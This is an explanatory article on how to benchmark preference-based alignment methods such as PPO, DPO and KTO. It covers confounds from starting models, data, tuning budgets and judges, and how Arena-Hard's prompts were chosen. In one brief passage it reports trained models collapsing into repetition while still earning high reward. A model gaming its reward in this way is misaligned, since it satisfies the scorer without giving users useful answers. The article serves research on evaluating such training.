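# Designing Benchmarks for Preference-Based Alignment Methods

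## What is compared, and the parts of a benchmark

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The method adjusts the language model so that it favours answers like the better one. Developers apply these methods late in training, once the model can write and follow instructions. They use them to shape qualities such as helpfulness, tone and caution, which people recognise more easily than they define. Researchers have published many competing methods since 2023, and they use benchmarks to choose between them. A benchmark is a common set of prompts with a procedure for judging the answers and adding up the judgements.

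### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). According to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators usually see both answers and rate their preference on a scale, either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Most training pipelines discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. "Chosen" therefore means better than the one alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong or both may be fine.

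To learn from such data, most methods assume a link between the quality of answers and the votes they get. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a voter prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

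Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The Bradley-Terry formula simplifies human preferences a good deal. It gives each answer one score, which implies one consistent ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Voters also disagree with each other. A 60% preference for the first answer can mean that every voter leans slightly towards it, or that 60% of voters strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other. Bradley-Terry assigns the same score difference, about 0.4, in both cases.

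### How PPO, DPO and KTO use the pairs

The oldest of the three methods uses a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer that outputs a single number to a language model, and they train it to minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by the same margin. Developers then train the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of the answers that scored well, in steps of limited size. Developers also add a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, that grows as the language model drifts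 from its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that PPO pursues, high reward minus the drift penalty, and solved it on paper. In the solution, an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the original did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities. For one pair, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it is

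$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before preference training. The ratio $\rho(y_c)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and $\rho(y_r)$ does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as $\log \rho(y_c)$ increases relative to $\log \rho(y_r)$. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given shift in probability affects the loss, and so how far the model moves from the reference. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round produces a larger update than one it already ranks correctly.

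At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training moves the logarithm to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The gap is 5, the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.47. If the logarithms instead move to −2 and −7, the gap and the loss are the same, but the chosen answer has become about seven times *less* probable. Lambert describes this as a known pattern in DPO training, where both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other text, which nobody compared, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model writes good answers. Checking what it writes requires generating answers and reading them.

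Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to learn from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. A thumbs-up button yields this kind of signal. KTO uses the same logarithm of a probability ratio as DPO, but measures each answer against a running estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. Training pushes good answers above that estimate and bad ones below it, and examples already far on either side have little further effect. Preference data can be converted for KTO by splitting each pair into two labelled answers, so *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compared DPO on 10,000 pairs with KTO on 20,000 rows. This conversion can mislabel answers, since a rejected answer may have been good, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call their version of it naive.

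Most other methods modify the DPO loss. IPO replaces the $-\log\sigma$ with the squared distance from a target gap, which removes the incentive to keep widening the gap. Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. *SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model, averages the log-probability over the length of the answer and requires a minimum margin. ORPO also drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the chosen answer. Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, so anyone comparing methods is looking for a small effect among large ones.

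### The parts of a benchmark

A comparison of alignment methods has six parts:

- the starting model, to which each method is applied and which has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that is, training to imitate example answers
- the training preferences
- the test prompts
- the judge, meaning the person or model that decides which of two answers is better at test time
- the comparison model, whose fixed answers every trained model has to face
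- the rule that turns the judgements into one number

The commonest such number is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the comparison model's. (The comparison model belongs to the test and has nothing to do with DPO's reference model, which belongs to the training.)

The table lists the parts of two experiments. The first is the summarisation test in the original DPO work. The second is from *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026), which compares SimPO with the paper's own variant of it, UIDPO.

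| Part | Rafailov and colleagues | Li and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-J, fine-tuned on human-written summaries | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Training preferences | Human votes between summaries of Reddit posts | About 60,000 pairs, labelled by a reward model |
| Test prompts | Reddit posts from the test split | The 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4; in a second run, Llama 3.3 70B |
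| Comparison answers | Human-written summaries | Answers by GPT-4, in the same release that judged the first run |
| Rule | Win rate | Win rate, raw and corrected for length |
| Result | DPO 61%, PPO 57% | GPT-4 judging: SimPO 51.9%, UIDPO 49.0%. Llama judging: SimPO 60.8%, UIDPO 63.2% (both length-corrected) |

As the first column shows, the "comparison model" need not be a model. Rafailov and colleagues used summaries written by people, and *LSC-DPO* (2026) used the chosen answers already in its data set. The choice of comparison answers determines what a score of 50% means. In the main experiments of Ethayarajh and colleagues, where many of the comparison answers came from human writers, only the larger models reached 50%. A score of 45% there would show that the model's answers were slightly less popular than a fairly strong set of answers, not that training had done harm.

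A win rate is also an indirect way to compare two methods, because each method's answers are judged against the comparison answers rather than the other method's. Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO directly. People preferred the DPO summaries to the PPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when a sentence in its instructions also asked about conciseness, so that sentence changed which method came out ahead.

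In Li and Xu's results, changing the judge reversed the order of the methods, but both gaps are under three points and the reported error is around 2.5, so the reversal may well be chance. The change had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. The starting model, before any preference training, scored 26.0% with GPT-4 as judge and 45.8% with Llama, so win rates from different set-ups are not comparable.

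*LSC-DPO* offers a cleaner case because it used the models that the SimPO researchers had released, without retraining them. It tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, under two judging set-ups. In one, SimPO led DPO by 20.1 to 16.3. In the other, DPO scored 2.3 and SimPO 1.8, a gap too small to count as a lead given error bars of 0.4 on each side. When models lose nearly every comparison, their scores have little room to differ.

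### Testing the trained model or testing the reward model

The benchmarks described so far test the language model that a method produces, using answers the model writes itself. A second family tests reward models, and the two are easy to confuse because both use prompts, pairs of answers and percentages. A reward model scores finished answers instead of writing its own, and the benchmark tests whether it gives the better answer the higher score.

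*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest form of this test. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one verified as better and one as worse. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the item counts as a win if the better answer scores higher. Random guessing wins 50% of items on average. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses items with one good answer among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. It averages the results from six subject areas with equal weight.

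These tests take little compute because they need no new training run and no judge at test time. But they don't show whether a high-scoring reward model will train a good language model. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results can be much worse when the reward model and the language model come from different model families, so picking the top-ranked reward model is not a reliable strategy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse language models after training.

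The inference fails in the other direction too. If a PPO-trained model does badly, the reward model may be at fault, or PPO may have made poor use of a good one. Best-of-N sampling helps to distinguish these cases. It draws N answers from the model as it was before preference training and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues included it as a baseline, with N as high as 128, because it uses the reward model without PPO.

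The DPO loss makes the language model an implicit reward model, so a DPO-trained model can be tested both on how well it scores answers and on how well it writes them. Lambert and colleagues evaluated many DPO-trained models as scorers in RewardBench and found that they did poorly on older preference test sets. This result does not establish how good the models' own answers are.

### One prompt, from vote to win rate

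A benchmark might include the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Choosing the prompt is the first design choice. The second is which model writes the candidate answers, and with how much randomness. Answer A might be three dry sentences recommending cold water and wool detergent, while answer B is longer, friendlier and recommends hot water, which will shrink the jumper.

Suppose three annotators vote between A and B, and A wins two to one. The people collecting the data choose who the annotators are, what their instructions emphasise and whether they may declare a tie. They also decide how to treat the split vote, which could be a sign of a noisy label. If they keep the pair, the usual format records A as chosen and B as rejected, as it would after a unanimous vote.

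*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) separates these steps from a further one, converting the judgement into a form that a method can use. DPO keeps the two answers as a pair. KTO treats A as a good answer and B as a bad one. For PPO, the pair helps train the reward model, and the language model later generates its own answers. Each method also has settings, such as $\beta$, that somebody has to choose.

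The test cannot reuse the wine prompt, because a model trained on it may simply have learned its answer. It instead uses a similar prompt from a separate set, "How do I get candle wax off a linen tablecloth?" The DPO-trained and KTO-trained models each answer it, and the comparison model's answer has already been saved. The judge sees the DPO answer and the comparison answer in random order and picks one, then does the same with the KTO answer and the comparison answer. At this stage, the benchmark's designer chooses the test prompts, the length and randomness of the answers, the comparison model, and the judge with its instructions.

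The last choice is the scoring rule. Suppose the benchmark has 200 test prompts and lets the judge declare ties. The DPO model wins on 112 prompts, loses on 80 and ties on 8. The KTO model wins on 104, loses on 72 and ties on 24.

| Treatment of ties | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Left out of the count | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Not a win | 56.0% | 52.0% |

Every row uses the same 400 judge decisions. Changing one line in the scoring script can produce a tie, a one-point lead for KTO or a four-point lead for DPO.

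## Holding everything but the method fixed

A difference between two trained models is evidence about their methods only if nothing else differed. Both models need the same starting model, preference data, training prompts, tuning effort, computing budget and code. It is often impossible to match all of these, because the methods have different requirements. PPO needs a reward model and prompts to answer during training, DPO can train on stored pairs alone, and ORPO was designed to replace SFT as well as preference training. The benchmark's designer therefore has to decide which differences are part of the methods and which come only from how the experiment was set up.

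### The starting model

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, applied DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO to three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. One version had no fine-tuning, one had SFT on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, and one was Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. CPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the chosen answer. All four methods used UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 160 chat questions, from 0 to 10.

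| Method | No SFT | After SFT | Mistral's instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.92 | 6.75 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 3.11 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.10 | 6.65 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.06 | 6.40 | 7.08 |

KTO scores highest from the first starting point, DPO from the second, and IPO from the third. The leads in the last two columns are only about 0.1, so those two winners are uncertain. Skipping SFT makes a much larger difference, lowering scores by 1.8 points for DPO and 3.1 for IPO, compared with 0.6 for KTO and 0.3 for CPO. CPO's imitation term may partly substitute for SFT, but this can't fully explain the smaller losses, because KTO has no such term and lost only slightly more than CPO.

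Whether SFT is the better starting point depends on the method. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, skipping SFT raised DPO's score from 30.6% to 36.0% and KTO's from 34.7% to 42.2%, but lowered IPO's from 31.3% to 19.9%.

Saeidi and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate (the size of each training step), the same β of 0.1 and one pass through the data. But the effect of β depends on the loss. In IPO it sets the target gap between the two log-ratios at 1/(2β), which is 5 here, while DPO has no target gap. Some of the reshuffling may therefore come from settings that suited some combinations of method and starting point better than others.

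The starting model can also change the size of a lead without changing which method leads. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 13-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. Starting from the pretrained model, DPO solved 0.24% and PPO 13.8%. Starting after SFT, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%. PPO's lead shrank from 13.6 points to 2.3. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the preference data and what the model would write, which hurts DPO more because PPO trains on the model's own answers.

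It is unclear how to give methods that merge SFT with preference training the same starting point as other methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) moved the imitation term of ORPO and a similar method into a separate SFT stage and added a β parameter to both, which improved them. The SFT stage can use little data, since most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5 to 10% of the SFT data. But a developer who picks ORPO to avoid a separate stage wants results for the original, so a benchmark should list both versions.

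Comparisons between base and instruct models often change the data along with the starting model. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used stored UltraFeedback pairs for base models, but for instruct models they built new pairs from the model's own answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did much the same, and found that some methods did better from base models and others from instruct models. That pattern could come from the starting model, the data or both. Model size is another variable, since *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found rankings that invert with scale.

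### Preference data and training prompts

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of data from that of the algorithm is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its scores are dated because it used 13-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 generation, but few later studies vary as many components one at a time. Ivison and colleagues first trained one SFT model with DPO on each of 14 preference data sets separately, and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model scored 56.8. The best data set, UltraFeedback, raised the score to 61.0. The worst, a set of public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, lowered it to 51.5, mostly because the model's safety score fell sharply.

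They then compared PPO and DPO on five of the data sets, using the same starting model and the same pairs for both methods. They cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average.

Comparing 9.5 points for data with 0.7 for the algorithm exaggerates the contrast, because 9.5 is the range across 14 options and 0.7 is the average difference between two. A closer comparison is a single change of dataset: with DPO, switching from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues to UltraFeedback added 3.2 points, more than four times the average effect of changing the algorithm. Choosing the better UltraFeedback answer by the average of several separate ratings instead of one overall rating added 0.7 points, the same as the average gain from switching from DPO to PPO.

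The average also obscures opposite results. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It led by 2.3 in safety, but nearly all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO was ahead by 12.1 points. On the other four data sets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

PPO can also learn from prompts without labelled answers. When Ivison and colleagues used the GSM8K training questions as prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46% to 62%. DPO cannot use such prompts directly. A benchmark that includes them would attribute gains from extra data to PPO's algorithm, but they should not simply be dropped, because the ability to use them is a real advantage of PPO. A benchmark can therefore run two comparisons, one with identical prompts and one in which each method uses everything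 it can. It can treat large reward models the same way, although replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised overall performance by only 0.6 points.

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed DPO, by wider margins. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45 times and DPO's 29 times, with 26 ties. On CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none.

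Xu and colleagues did not treat PPO and DPO equally in their code experiments. They trained PPO for 16 passes, with a reward based on running each program against test cases, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained DPO for one pass because its performance deteriorated, and they tuned only the batch size, keeping the learning rate and β fixed. They did vary β on dialogue and APPS and found that it made little difference to DPO's performance. Still, when a model that started at 15.2% scores zero after DPO, a bad training run could explain the result as easily as a flaw in the method.

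### The code behind a method's name

Xu and colleagues also improved their PPO code step by step. The table gives the results on the introductory APPS problems with a 34-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model after SFT | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| + rescaling each answer's advantage (how far it beat expectations) | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
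| + letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one | 44.4% |
| DPO, repeated on fresh answers | 34.2% |

DPO beats the basic version of the PPO code by 16 points but loses to the final version by 10, and a results table would list both versions as "PPO". Ivison and colleagues compared five open versions of PPO on eight such implementation details, and no two matched on all of them.

### Equal tuning runs or equal compute

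DPO is simpler than PPO, but its results depend just as much on how it is set up. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tried combinations of learning rate and β on a 4-billion-parameter model in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They estimated that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons, a larger gap than DPO's improvement over the starting model, which corresponded to 73.3%. The worst combinations finished below the starting model. Good settings also did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or data sets, so copying each method's published settings into a new benchmark favours whichever method happens to be closer to its best settings there.

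Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Most of the advantages over DPO that earlier papers had reported disappeared, and the other methods performed about as well as DPO or worse. This suggests that many published improvements came partly from better tuning. The main remaining difference was between losses that compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, as DPO does, and losses that raise or lower each answer's probability separately.

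Trying more settings produces a higher score even when the method is no better. Suppose two methods are identical and randomly chosen settings give normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 3 settings will score about 1.7 points above the mean, and the best of 27 about 4.0 points above it. The method with 27 tries will therefore lead by about 2.3 points on average, only because more settings were tried.

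Giving each method the same number of runs also separates a method's quality from its speed, which suits a developer who will train one important model and has enough compute for either method. Speed matters to almost everyone else, which is the case for giving each method equal compute instead. Ivison and colleagues needed 9 hours to train a model with DPO and 3 days with PPO, plus 10 hours for the reward model. On equal hardware, 27 DPO runs would take 243 hours, enough time to train one reward model and do three PPO runs. Equal compute therefore brings back the imbalance of 27 tries against 3, though here the imbalance reflects a real disadvantage of PPO.

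The result of a single comparison can also depend on computing time. Ivison and colleagues found a faster way to run PPO on UltraFeedback that cut training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data. The slower PPO set-up had scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so repeating the experiment can apparently change the score by about half a point. PPO's lead on this data set is between 0.1 and 1.2 points, depending on which PPO run one counts.

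The same question arises for new variants of DPO. Pre-DPO trains a model once, uses the result as the reference model, and then trains the original model again, so it needs twice as many training runs as plain DPO. Pan and colleagues, who proposed the method, report average gains of about 2.5 points on two chat benchmarks. A reader deciding whether to adopt it would want to know how well DPO does with twice the search budget.

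Giving each method the same number of runs is not quite neutral either, because the runs cover more values of each setting when a method has fewer settings. SimPO has three main settings to search (learning rate, β and margin) and DPO has two, so 27 runs are enough to try every combination of three values per setting for SimPO and five for DPO, with two DPO runs left over. To avoid trying every combination, Pan and colleagues fix the learning rate, find the best β or margin, and then search for the learning rate. This takes fewer runs but can miss settings that work well only together.

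A benchmark can let readers compare methods both at equal numbers of runs and at equal compute by reporting each method's best score after 1, 3, 9 and 27 runs, along with the hours per run. Stopping weak runs early reduces the compute needed. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20 to 30% of training already helps predict which settings will do best.

The rule for picking the best run must also be the same for every method, and DPO's loss on held-out pairs is a bad basis for it. In the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, the settings with the lowest loss fell on average about halfway between the best and the worst. The best settings also depend on the evaluation target. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was one-fifth of the best rate for fixed-answer tests.

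### Eighteen methods on one tuning budget

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, applied equal tuning on a much larger scale, with over 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's AI chips. The paper gives the number of algorithms as sixteen in one place and seventeen in another, but reports results for eighteen. All of them started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained with SFT for the relevant task.

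Spangher and colleagues trained each method in three set-ups across two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful and harmless conversations. For summaries, they used a learned reward model in one set-up and a simple rule that rewarded overlap with a reference summary and penalised length in the other. For conversations, they used only a learned reward model.

In each, the team searched three settings per method, usually trying three values for each setting. The learning rate and the weight of the drift penalty were common to all methods. The third setting depended on the method. For example, it was the randomness of the answers for PPO and the number of candidates for best-of-N. The team consulted the methods' inventors about the choices. They filtered the runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the selected models' answers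 with the starting model's on 200 prompts.

| Method | Type | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | reinforcement learning | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | direct | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | direct | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | sampling | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | reinforcement learning | 64% | 67% |
| GPO | direct | 64% | 49% |
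| RSO | sampling | 61% | 66% |
| DRO | direct | 61% | 58% |
| PPO | reinforcement learning | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | direct | 57% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | reinforcement learning | 56% | 59% |
| IQLearn | reinforcement learning | 52% | 54% |
| EXO | direct | 51% | 48% |
| SLiC | direct | 48% | 52% |
| Policy iteration | reinforcement learning | 48% | 49% |
| PCL | reinforcement learning | 45% | 45% |
| DQN | reinforcement learning | 35% | 42% |

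Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as the top group. REINFORCE is an old, simple algorithm that raises the probability of answers in proportion to their reward, and its baseline version first subtracts the expected reward. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers.

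The win rates support GRPO, DPO and both forms of REINFORCE on the two tasks, but not IPO as a general choice, since it did no better than chance on conversations. Best-of-N was level with PPO on conversations. With 200 prompts and a judge that is right about 70% of the time, the order of neighbouring rows means little.

Spangher and colleagues describe the search as having a fixed compute budget, but they fix the number of settings, and a best-of-8 run uses more compute because it generates eight answers for every prompt. The full grid would come to 27 runs for each of 18 methods in three set-ups, or 1,458 in all, and the paper does not account for the other 2,000 or so. The best learning rate for DPO, GRPO and both forms of REINFORCE was the lowest of the three stated values in all three set-ups, so an even lower rate may work better. For several other methods, the best rate was not one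 of the three stated values.

Some models also collapsed into repetition while still receiving high rewards. Spangher and colleagues warn about this and about the small size of their model.

### Online and offline versions

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as an offline method that trains on preference pairs collected beforehand. Spangher and colleagues used an online version, which gathers new preferences during training. In a typical online version, the model being trained writes two answers, a reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss uses the new pair.

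Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, which helps to explain why it beat PPO, by 69% to 58% on summaries and 69% to 59% on conversations, while Ivison and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead of offline DPO. PPO learns from its own new answers and offline DPO doesn't, so comparing them mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of fresh data. Online DPO has fresh data too. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and it would be a mistake to cite the win rates of Spangher and colleagues as evidence for ordinary, offline DPO.

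Their version of DPO seems to use a different formula as well. They tried β values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and reported that 0 worked best for summaries. With a β of 0, the original DPO loss would be constant at 0.69, and the model would learn nothing. β must therefore do something else in their code, probably set the weight of a separate penalty.

Xu and colleagues compared offline DPO with an online version, iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers each round and a reward model labels them. On dialogue, offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under a separate reward model, so iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. Part of that gain may come from the labels, since humans labeled the offline pairs and a reward model labeled the new ones. On a safety data set, iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 99.9% in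 four rounds, but its answers became less helpful. On the APPS problems, it stayed below the starting model.

A benchmark that includes offline DPO, online DPO and PPO with the same reward model can separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of the algorithm. The first is mainly the gap between offline and online DPO, and the second is mainly the gap between online DPO and PPO. Online DPO also needs its own entry in the compute budget because it generates answers during training. Ivison and colleagues found that this step took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so online DPO loses most of offline DPO's time advantage over PPO.

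### What a benchmark report must state

Another team can check a ranking only if it can reconstruct every row. For each method, the report needs to give:

- the exact starting model, the data used for its SFT, and the reference model if that is a different one
- the version and number of the preference pairs, who or what wrote the answers and labelled them, and any cleaning
- the prompts that the method answered during training, and the size and training data of any reward model
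- whether the method ran online or offline, and the loss as a formula, including what β does in it
- the code library and version, with details such as batch size and the rescaling of rewards
- every setting tried, the number of runs including failed ones, and whether the winning values lay at the edge of the search
- the prompts and the score used to choose the winning run, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint within it
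- the type of hardware and the hours used, per run and in total, with reward-model training and answer generation included

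## Collecting the test prompts

After fixing the training side of a comparison, the designer chooses prompts for testing the trained models. This choice matters because the same two models can rank differently on programming questions than on requests for advice. Designers can take prompts from logs of real use, ask crowd workers for them, write them themselves, hire experts to write them, reuse older tests, or generate them with a language model.

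### Five sources of prompts

Logs are the obvious source of realistic prompts. Two large sources are Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers, and WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. But their prompts are typical only of the people who use those services. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers are overrepresented among Chatbot Arena's users, and that a release of 33,000 samples contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

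On Chatbot Arena and in many crowd-written data sets, the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as a problem because what people want affects both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. If everyone who values caution asks about medicine and everyone who values directness asks about code, the votes can't show whether caution suits medical questions or only the people who asked them. Having one group write the test prompts and another judge the answers weakens the link between prompts and preferences.

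Experts can write harder questions, but hiring them is expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) reports that GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, cost over $120,000, or about $240 per question. Reusing existing prompts costs almost nothing, but the prompts can be repetitive or too easy. AlpacaEval took its prompts from several older data sets, and *WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) reports that they included over 20 requests for recipes and questions as easy as the capital of Australia. If a reward-model test reuses prompts from the chat benchmark it is supposed to predict, the two may agree partly because they share prompts, which is why Malik and colleagues used new ones.

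| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Cost | Privacy risk | Contamination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | High, for that service's users | Mostly low before filtering | Low once the logs exist | High | High if the logs are public |
| Crowd workers | Medium, since instructions shape the prompts | Varies | Medium | Low | Low until release |
| Designers or experts | Depends on how well they know the users | Can be very high | High | Low | Low until release |
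| Older tests | Same as the older test | Often too low for current models | Almost none | Low | Highest |
| Language models | Uncertain, since nobody asked these questions | Adjustable, but needs checking | Very low | Low | High if the same model wrote the training prompts |

### How BenchBuilder chose the prompts for Arena-Hard

Most logged prompts are too easy or too vague to tell good models apart. In 2024, Li and colleagues built BenchBuilder, a pipeline that uses language models to pick out the useful ones, and produced the first version of Arena-Hard with it. It works in five steps:

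1. Take 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and remove duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn.
2. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Group neighbouring prompts into topics, about 4,000 in all.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
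4. Discard prompts that score below 6 and topics that average below 5. More than 500 topics remain.
5. Choose 250 of these topics at random and take two prompts from each. Check the resulting 500 for personal information and offensive content.

Li and colleagues put the cost at about $500, or $45 if the open model Llama 3 70B does the scoring. The first figure assumes 250 tokens (word fragments) per prompt at $10 per million tokens. That token count seems low, because the scoring instructions require an explanation of every quality, but even several times $500 would be cheap compared with GPQA.

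The score counts the kinds of demand that a prompt makes, which is only loosely related to how hard the prompt is. "Yo, what up my brother" gets 0. A question about who was US president in 1975 gets 4, above the mean of about 3.4 in a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. A school physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane gets 6, which is enough to pass. About 18% of the sample scored 6 or more, and only 0.2% scored 7.

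To test whether higher-scored prompts separate models better, Li and colleagues drew 50 prompts at each score and used them to compare three pairs of stronger and weaker models: GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x7B. In each pair, the stronger model's lead tended to grow with the score. The measurements are rough, since each one pools about 100 prompts and could be off by up to 10 points either way. GPT-4-Turbo also both scored the prompts and judged the answers, so the trend may partly reflect which prompts are easy for that model to judge.

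A comparison with unfiltered prompts is more convincing because it checks the rankings against human votes. Li and colleagues ranked 20 models with Arena-Hard and with two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-vote ranking was 0.95 for Arena-Hard, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for the random sets. The random sets confidently separated 75% and 76% of model pairs, nearly as many as Arena-Hard's 81%. So filtering improved the order of the models more than it improved the benchmark's ability to tell them apart.

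The original prompts are now mainly of historical interest. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used the "hard" part of version 2.0, which has 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts. Its comparison model is OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and its judge is Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1. *RSI Arena* (2026) still used Arena-Hard 2.0 in October 2026 to compare twelve models, ten of which scored under 6%. Version 2.0 is therefore too hard for many of the small models that researchers usually use to test alignment methods.

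### Hard prompts and ordinary users

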